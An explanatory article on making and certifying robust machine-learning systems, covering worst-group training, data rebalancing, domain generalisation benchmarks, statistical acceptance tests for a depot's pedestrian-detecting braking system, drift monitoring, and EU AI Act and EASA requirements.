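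Ordinary training selects A because its average error, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, is the lowest. Group training on day and night selects B, whose worst-group error is 12%. B's average error is 0.9 points higher than A's at the original mix of images, but at a site with equal amounts of day and night, A's error is 16% and B's is 8.5%. The two models have the same average error when night makes up one seventh of the images, or about 14%, so an operator who knows its own mix can choose between them without considering the worst case.

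The group version needs a group label for every training case. Another version needs no labels. It lets B contain every subpopulation that makes up at least a share s of the data, the same kind of set used in the search for a finished model's worst subpopulation. Training then minimises the average loss over the share s of cases with the highest loss. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) call this average by its statistical name, the *superquantile*, in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*.

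### When the set of distributions is too large

The developer should limit the set to conditions within the ODD rather than add every imaginable one. The last column of the table shows what happens with fog so dense that the camera records almost nothing. Model C brakes when it is even slightly uncertain, which is sensible in such fog, and its worst error over all three conditions is the lowest. The objective therefore selects C, though C is wrong four times as often as A or B in the conditions that the depot has. The tractors stop when visibility falls below 50 m, so the dense fog is outside the ODD.

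If inputs under one condition lack the evidence needed for a correct answer, training cannot reduce the error there much. That condition then dominates the training objective, and the model becomes overcautious under all other conditions.

Without group labels, the set is too large if s, the share of records that training concentrates on, is too small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training records have the wrong label. An accurate model has a high loss on those 20 because its predictions differ from their labels. In ordinary training they carry 2% of the weight. If training concentrates on the 10% of records with the highest loss, they carry 20% of the weight. At s = 2% they carry all of it, and the model is trained only to fit wrong labels.

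Kim and colleagues deal with this by trimming. In the simple case where the total loss is a sum over records, their method discards the small share of records with the highest losses, then trains on the highest-loss part of the rest. They developed it for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death, and report much better results for the worst group on two standard datasets. However, rare but genuine cases also have high losses. At the depot, trimming might discard records of the mechanic crouching behind a trailer along with the wrongly labelled ones, so someone should check what it removes.

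Giovannelli and colleagues moderate worst-case training in another way, by minimising the average of the highest losses and the average of the lowest losses as two separate goals, then picking a compromise between them. In their experiments with distribution shift, the resulting models were more robust than models from ordinary training and varied less between tests, with competitive accuracy.

### Rebalancing the data

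The simplest way to give a weak group more influence is to change its share of the training data. Suppose the developer has 8,100 day images and 900 night images and wants equal numbers. *Under-sampling* discards 7,200 day images, which leaves only 1,800 images. *Over-sampling* uses each night image nine times, which keeps all the data but adds no information about night. Collecting 7,200 new night images is the most expensive option, but the only one that can teach the model about situations missing from the original 900.

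Rebalancing the answers themselves distorts the model's probabilities. If 2% of patients have a disease and the developer trains on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the model's probabilities will be based on a disease rate of 50%. For a patient whose symptoms are ten times as likely in the sick as in the healthy, the correct probability is 10/(10 + 49) = 17%, but the model will output 10/(10 + 1) = 91%. The developer has to adjust the probabilities to the real disease rate, or the system will raise far too many alarms.

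### Which mix of groups to aim for

Equal shares are the usual target, but Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that many unequal mixes work about as well. One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of water or land. Either kind of bird can appear on either background, which gives four groups. If most waterbirds in the training data are on water, the model learns to rely on the background and fails on waterbirds on land.

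Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified model that uses one feature for the bird and one for the background. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the two features separate the classes, τ the weight that the model gives to the background relative to the bird, and b its general leaning towards one class. The accuracy in each group is

Φ((m₁ ± τ·m₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²·m₂)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The first sign is plus if the background matches the bird and minus if it doesn't, and the second depends on the class. (The formula printed in the main text has a wrong sign for one of the classes, but the appendix works with these signs.)

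The following numbers use m₁ = m₂ = 2, as in the paper's example. With equal shares, the background carries no information about the bird, so τ and b are 0 and accuracy is Φ(√2) = 92.1% in every group. If instead about 94% of the birds in each class are on their usual background, the most accurate model for those data has τ = 0.5. Its accuracy is 97% where background and bird match but only 74% where they don't, an average of 85% over the four groups.

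The formula also shows why the groups don't need to be the same size. If 80% of the waterbirds and 80% of the landbirds are on water, the background still gives no information about the class, so τ stays at 0 and the accuracy at 92.1%. In this model, the misleading feature only has to be equally common in both classes. A developer who can't find many birds on land could therefore add landbirds on water. However, the theory assumes there are enough examples to learn the best model, and a real network might still do badly on a group with only a few dozen pictures.

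The team trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many unequal mixes matched or exceeded the accuracy of the balanced one. A few of the 343 would exceed it by chance, but the broad pattern agrees with the theory, in which the cutoff for the top tenth of mixes was 91.8% accuracy, just below the balanced mix's 92.1%.

Pan and colleagues decide which examples to collect next by calculating how small changes in the mix of data would affect the average accuracy over the groups, then moving the mix in the direction that improves it fastest. This direction differs most from a move towards equal shares when nearly all the data belong to one class. In experiments from three starting mixes, it improved accuracy faster than moving towards equal shares. The researchers had picked those three because the theory predicted a large difference, so the benefit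 in a typical project should be smaller.

They also used the method to choose a target for resampling 9,000 bird images:

| Training data | Average accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Over-sampled to equal shares | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| Over-sampled to the calculated mix | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Under-sampled to equal shares | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| Under-sampled to the calculated mix | 90.1% | 84.8% |

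Repeating images until the shares were equal did not improve the worst group's accuracy, while the calculated mix raised it by 16.5 points. The two figures for under-sampling to equal shares cannot both be right, because the worst group cannot be more accurate than the average of all the groups. If the 83.7% figure is correct, the calculated mix improved the worst group's accuracy by only about one point over under-sampling. Whichever figure is wrong, discarding images worked far better than repeating them.

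The method requires group labels and becomes much more complicated with more than two features. Pan and colleagues also estimated the clarity of the features from accuracy on test data, which gave the method a little information about the test set. A real project should use validation data for this estimate instead.

Rebalancing can be limited to a network's last layer. Several methods train the whole network in the ordinary way, then retrain only that layer on a small, usually balanced set, which requires far fewer labelled examples of the rare groups. When Pan and colleagues used an unequal mix of groups instead in four such methods, accuracy in the worst-performing group stayed the same or improved.

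### Dropping signals that depend on local practice

If a signal is useful only because of how one site works, the developer can remove it. In the patient example, the model treated the order for a blood test as a sign of disease, and its error was 14% at the original hospital. Suppose a version without that signal is wrong about 16% of patients in every group. Its error is 2 points higher at the original hospital, but it stays at 16% however doctors order tests. The first model's error rises above 16% when doctors cut testing from 50% to about 30% of all patients.

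Deleting the column that records the order may not be enough. A laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, so the model can still use a missing result as a sign that the doctor didn't order one. The developer could delete the results too, but they contain useful medical information. Subbaswamy and colleagues kept the results in their robust sepsis model and weighted the patients instead. This gave the model a significant advantage only in the worst 10% or less of the test population.

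Some methods try to find stable signals automatically by comparing *domains*, which are separate sources of data such as hospitals or image styles. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. CORAL makes the averages and correlations of features similar across domains.

It is a mistake to remove information about the site when the correct answer depends on the site. If identical flats cost €200,000 in one city and €400,000 in another, a model without data on the city can at best predict a price in between. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues for giving the model data about the domain in such cases, so that it can adapt its prediction. The developer therefore has to decide whether a local signal reflects a habit that may change or a fact needed for accurate predictions.

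### Does special training beat careful ordinary training?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised serious doubts about specialised methods for training on several domains to perform well on a new one. Researchers had published many such methods but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. The pair built a common test bed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ordinary training. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

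Ordinary training did as well as any specialised method. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with the best published result of 84.5%. On three other datasets, it beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. These leads partly reflect the use of a larger network than in most earlier work on PACS.

Comparisons within DomainBed are fairer. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, published in 2026, lists PACS results taken largely from DomainBed and averaged over the four hidden styles: 85.5% for ordinary training, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for group distributionally robust training and 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation. The low score for group training is not surprising, since its objective protects the worst of the known groups and does not cover an unknown one.

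Better tuning widened the lead of ordinary training, and *ERM++* (2023) reports that the improved version outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

The results of the newest large comparison favour some specialised methods more than its summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on 95 tasks, and concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. But in the main results, which cover ten combinations of dataset and input types, three of the eight had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten. One of them, MOOSA, which also trains the network to reconstruct one kind of input from another, led ordinary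 training by 1.0 to 8.3 points, with a mean of 3.5.

The caution is still justified, because a method's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. MBCD was the most accurate method for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, at 64.9% compared with 59.8% for ordinary training, but it came last in diagnosing motor faults, slightly behind ordinary training. All the methods also performed much worse when an input was corrupted or missing.

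In the motor data, the task was to diagnose faults under an operating condition absent from training. Ordinary training reached 69.9% and MOOSA 78.2%, but a network trained on the new condition reached 99.9%, so MOOSA closed only 28% of the gap. A depot that can collect labelled examples from its own site will probably gain more from them than from any of these methods.

### What large-scale pretraining changes

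Most developers now start with a network already trained on an enormous collection of data and *fine-tune* it, which means they continue training it on their own examples. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, as among the most widely used starting points because they cope well with new domains. Fine-tuning can erode this ability because the network may lose general features that the developer's own examples do not require. Some methods therefore change only selected parameters, or average the parameters over the course of training.

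Pretraining may be one reason why specialised methods often add little. Dong and colleagues used networks pretrained on large video and sound collections to recognise activities, but a small network without pretraining for motor faults. The largest gain from a specialised method was on the motor-fault task. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that pretraining explains the difference.

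It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit of pretraining is robustness. The web has many cartoons and sketches, so a network pretrained on web images was probably trained on images in the "unseen" styles of PACS. This familiarity helps an operator, but only under conditions that are common on the web, unlike a trailer yard seen through a wet lens.

### Perturbations to keep out of training

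Once a system has been trained on an alteration, such as one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, that alteration can no longer test how the system handles changes it wasn't trained on. If the developer trains on every kind of fog, dirt and glare in the evaluator's test, the result is again a held-out score, which measures performance on new examples of familiar conditions and gives no information about conditions that nobody has listed.

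Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply this rule in DomainBed. One of its datasets contains handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and each angle is a domain. They do not allow training on randomly rotated digits, because that would reveal the hidden angle. They also give each angle its own digits, whereas the usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle.

Choosing among finished models by their test scores can also leak information about the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same kind of 300-image test. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average by luck. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz choose settings on the test domain, they allow at most 20 evaluations per method and do not accept the results as valid benchmark scores.

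One way to hold some conditions back for testing is to make the changes more severe than in training. When Chen and colleagues trained the simulated walking robots with domain randomisation, they varied gravity and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, while their tests ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times. The mildest tests, at 0.9 and 1.1, were at the edge of the training range, so only the stronger ones were unfamiliar. A humanoid robot was trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and tested with a delay of 80. These tests show whether performance collapses just outside the training range, but not how the system handles a different kind of change.

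Holding back a whole kind of change creates a dilemma. If the depot has fog, a system that has never trained on fog will probably be less safe there. The developer can get round this by adapting a procedure that DomainBed uses to choose settings. For four kinds of alteration, it trains four trial models, each without one of them, and tests each model on the one it lacks. It then trains the final model on all four. Suppose the results are:

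| Alteration | Accuracy when left out of training | Accuracy of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 91% | 95% |
| Dirt on the lens | 78% | 95% |
| Low sun | 93% | 95% |
| Headlamp glare | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 88% | 95% |

The operator should expect about 95% under the four listed changes, but closer to 88% under an unlisted one, and perhaps as little as 78%. Even this estimate may be too high, because an unlisted change could differ more from the four than they differ from each other. The procedure takes five training runs instead of one.

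The evaluator still needs to test with some changes that the developer has never used, even in trial models. If the system fails on one of them and the developer trains on it to fix the fault, repeating the test can confirm the fix. But that change no longer tests how the system handles unfamiliar conditions, so the evaluator has to replace it.

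## Deciding whether and where the system may be used

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the operator may use the system. At the depot this is the haulage company, which would have to answer for an accident. It can approve the system for all or part of the operational design domain (ODD), send it back for retraining, or reject it.

### From results to a decision

The company requires 98% detection in fog and snow, and 99% in clear weather, when the tractors do most of their driving. It compares the result for each condition with the requirement for that condition. The results in the table are invented. All the approaches took place in the yard, because tests in artificial fog do not predict performance in real fog well enough to replace tests in real fog. The upper limit is the highest miss rate consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level.

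| Condition | Approaches | People missed | Upper limit on miss rate | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1% | Pass |
| Clear, night | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1% | Pass |
| Fog, visibility 200–1,000 m | 149 | 0 | 2.0% | 2% | Pass |
| Fog, visibility 100–200 m | 149 | 0 | 2.0% | 2% | Pass |
| Fog, visibility 50–100 m | 149 | 9 | 10.3% | 2% | Fail |
| Snow | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 2% | Too few trials |

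The system missed 9 of 1,087 people overall, an average detection rate of 99.2%, which is above both requirements. A manager who saw only this average would approve the system everywhere, although it missed 6% of people in the thickest fog. Weighting the conditions by how often they occur would hide this failure even more, because such thick fog is rare.

The company also has to weigh failures by the harm they do. A person the system misses may die, while a false stop wastes a few seconds, so a low number of false stops cannot make up for missed people. The system still has to meet its separate limit of one false stop in eight hours. In this example, the evaluator drove for 24 hours in fog without a false stop, which is just enough, because a system that averaged one false stop every eight hours would have only a 5% chance of doing that.

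Whether a restriction can solve the problem depends on whether the operator can recognise the failing condition and avoid it. The yard has a visibility sensor, so the company can approve the system for part of the ODD:

> The braking system may operate when the yard sensor shows a visibility of at least 120 m and there is no snow. In all other conditions, drivers shall stop the tractors.

The limit is 120 m instead of 100 m because the sensor can read up to 15% too high. The system is not approved for use in snow until the evaluator has run more trials.

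If the nine misses had been people in dark clothing on clear nights, no restriction would have helped, because the company cannot choose what visiting lorry drivers wear. The company would send the system back for retraining if more examples could plausibly fix the fault. If the camera collected too little light to show these people at all, retraining would not help, and the company should reject the system.

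### What a run of successes proves

The calculation that gave the depot its 149 approaches works for any failure rate *p*. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. It applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled, so 300 successes on clear days provide no evidence about the failure rate in snow.

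The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluator makes 25 approaches on each of 12 mornings, 300 in all. Approaches on the same morning share the same light, fog and dirt on the lens. If results from the same morning have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 approaches give only as much information as roughly 300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%.

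A test that allows no misses protects the company but often rejects good systems. A system that detects 99.5% of people has a 47% chance of completing 149 approaches without a miss, and an 11% chance of doing so in all three bands of fog. Allowing three misses in 386 approaches protects the company equally well against accepting a system that detects only 98% of people, and raises the 99.5% system's chance of passing in a single band to 87%. The extra trials mainly benefit the developer, who might reasonably pay for them.

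Before the test begins, the company has to choose the number of trials and how many misses to allow. One miss in 236 approaches would be acceptable if the company had planned for that from the start. But suppose it plans 149 approaches, allowing no misses, and extends the test to 236 after seeing one. A system that detects exactly 98% of people then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.9% to 7.5%.

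### Testing a retrained system

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the developer submits ten versions that each detect exactly 98% of people, and each is tested on 149 new approaches, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The company can keep the overall risk at 5% by dividing it among the attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, every version would need 228 approaches without a miss.

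Reusing the same recordings is worse, because the developer can adjust the model to detect just the nine people it missed in fog. Even a "pass" or "fail" gives the developer some information each time. The evaluator can give the developer the failed recordings to help with the repair, but then needs new ones for the next test. That test should cover every condition, because training that improves performance in fog may make it worse at night.

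Hodge and colleagues point out that when a model fails, the developer can collect more data or redefine the requirement. Changing the requirement is legitimate if the operation changes too, but lowering it from 98% to 94% because the system scored 94% would only hide the failure. The depot's detection distance of 20 m assumed a speed of 20 km/h. At 10 km/h a tractor stops in 5.7 m, so detection at 10 m would leave enough margin, and the system might manage that in thick fog. The evaluator would have to test it with another 149 approaches at the lower speed.

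### Getting the limits to the operator

The approval should state limits in quantities the operator can measure, such as visibility in metres. It should also give the model version, the type of camera and the number of trials in each condition. It should list untested conditions separately from failed ones, since further trials may be enough to add the untested ones to the approval. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking every applicant what the system should not be used for.

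People forget written limits, especially when a shift is running late. The developer can connect the sensor to the tractor's controls so that the tractor stops automatically when visibility falls below 120 m.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

The visibility sensor covers only a condition listed in the ODD. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch unlisted conditions too, such as condensation inside the lens. In one simple form, a program measures the distance from each new input to the nearest training examples and raises an alert if it exceeds a threshold.

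Most alerts may be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 approaches involve unfamiliar conditions, and the detector flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It will raise about 48 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so only 19% of alerts will be correct. If the tractor stops at each alert, it will stop needlessly about once every 50 approaches. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the unfamiliar conditions. A correct alert can also be unnecessary, because the model may handle an unfamiliar input, such as a trailer in a new colour, well.

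The detector can also miss inputs on which the model fails, because the model can be wrong even on inputs close to its training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign model whose training settings gave the best overall score but left it unable to recognise one sign. If that sign appears in the training data, a detector that compares inputs with those data will not flag it.

A detector that examines inputs one at a time also cannot detect a change in how often each kind occurs, such as the drop in influenza between January and July. To detect that, the operator has to monitor rates over many cases. For the London breast-screening system, 1,000 screenings could have been enough. The system had recalled 6.5% of women in the older data, so a hospital would have expected about 65 recalls, with a standard deviation of 8. At 11.3%, the rate in one of the London services, there would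 have been 113, six standard deviations more than expected. The hospital could have noticed this change without knowing which women had cancer, but it would have needed that information to find out whether the system had become less accurate.

Before the system goes into use, the developer and operator should agree on what happens after an alert. Hodge and colleagues recommend a plan that covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to correct the cause. At the depot, the tractor might slow to walking pace while the driver checks the lens. If alerts continue even though the lens is clean, the company would suspend the approval and ask the evaluator to investigate.

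### When to test again

The system needs a full retest after a new model version, a new camera, or an update to the camera's software. Suppliers sometimes make such changes without telling anyone, so the operator's contract should require notice. Even a small error in the surrounding software can matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that expects temperatures in Celsius and receives them in Fahrenheit.

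A new site or a wider ODD requires tests of the new conditions. The company should also order a test after a near miss, a lasting change in the rate of alerts or false stops, or a change in working habits, such as a new night shift. To catch slow changes that nobody notices, it can repeat a small test at fixed intervals. Sixty approaches a year without a miss would be evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. That evidence is too weak for a new approval, but a test of this size is enough to reveal a serious decline.

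### What official texts ask for

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises US government test teams. It explains that many AI components can no longer be tested comprehensively, partly because small changes in input can alter the output, which also makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and checking that each requirement has a workable test programme. This first edition leaves emerging issues with generative AI to later editions.

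Europe's new AI specifications for aviation are not yet final. EASA published guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people in March 2024, and released a wider draft for a ten-week consultation in June 2026. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on that proposal closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal, with rules for particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

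In its paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and a plan for detecting data drift after deployment. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the current guidelines call for proof that tests cover the operational design domain (ODD) completely, with no critical gaps. This standard is far more demanding than pairwise coverage.

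Article 15 of the AI Act is binding law, but it sets no pass mark. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans, such as stopping a tractor when its camera fails. Developers must also state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. This duty does not explicitly cover robustness, so a developer might satisfy it with a single average, leaving the depot without information on how the system performs in fog.

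An amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Moving an old system to a foggier yard changes its operating conditions but not its design, so the company would need a new test even if the act did not require one.

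Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the act's high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, while cars, aircraft and trains get their AI requirements through their own legislation. The July regulation moved machinery into this second group. If an EU depot's tractors count as machinery and their braking system counts as high-risk, the developer will have to follow the machinery rules instead of Article 15. The Commission must add AI requirements similar to the act's own to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

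### Fixed thresholds or judgement by setting

With a fixed numerical threshold, the developer knows in advance what it has to achieve, and a company can't lower its standards after seeing the results. Evaluators can also apply the threshold consistently, which is difficult with a phrase such as "appropriate level".

Aviation sets numerical limits for hardware failures, with stricter limits for more serious ones. It sets none for software, where engineers instead follow a development process whose rigour depends on the harm a failure could cause. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), learned components do not fit this approach well, partly because their behaviour comes mainly from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. An engineer can check each instruction against a requirement but cannot do the same with millions of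 learned parameters.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a threshold for such a component. Its example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for the signs, and aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis had allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to missed signs. A four-hour flight passes two signs on average, so the limit per sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000. Showing that the system meets this limit would take about 15,000 independent trials with no failures.

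The same example also supports judging the system separately for each setting. The limit depends on the pilots being alert, so an aircraft without pilots would need a stricter one. The failure rate depends on how often difficult signs occur, so the same model could meet the limit at one airport and exceed it at another.

A threshold for single images can also be misleading. Pai's component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. Suppose six are enough, and the model misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the component will overlook about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. If they all come from the same 10% of signs, for example because of low sun, it will overlook one sign in ten, even though the score per image is the same.

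EASA and the EU legislators allow requirements to vary between systems. *Recital 74*, an explanatory part of the EU AI Act, ties the appropriate level of robustness to the system's purpose and the state of the art. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the reliance placed on the system. It says that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all of its outputs.

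Relying on judgement is risky because the developer, who wants the system approved, may be the one who judges. An operator can reduce this risk by using judgement only to set the threshold, then comparing the test results with it. The depot chose 98% for its own yard, based on what an attentive driver can do, and another depot with more people on foot might choose 99.5%. Once the company has recorded the 98% threshold and the reasons for it, a system that misses nine times in 149 approaches fails, however well it performs in clear weather.
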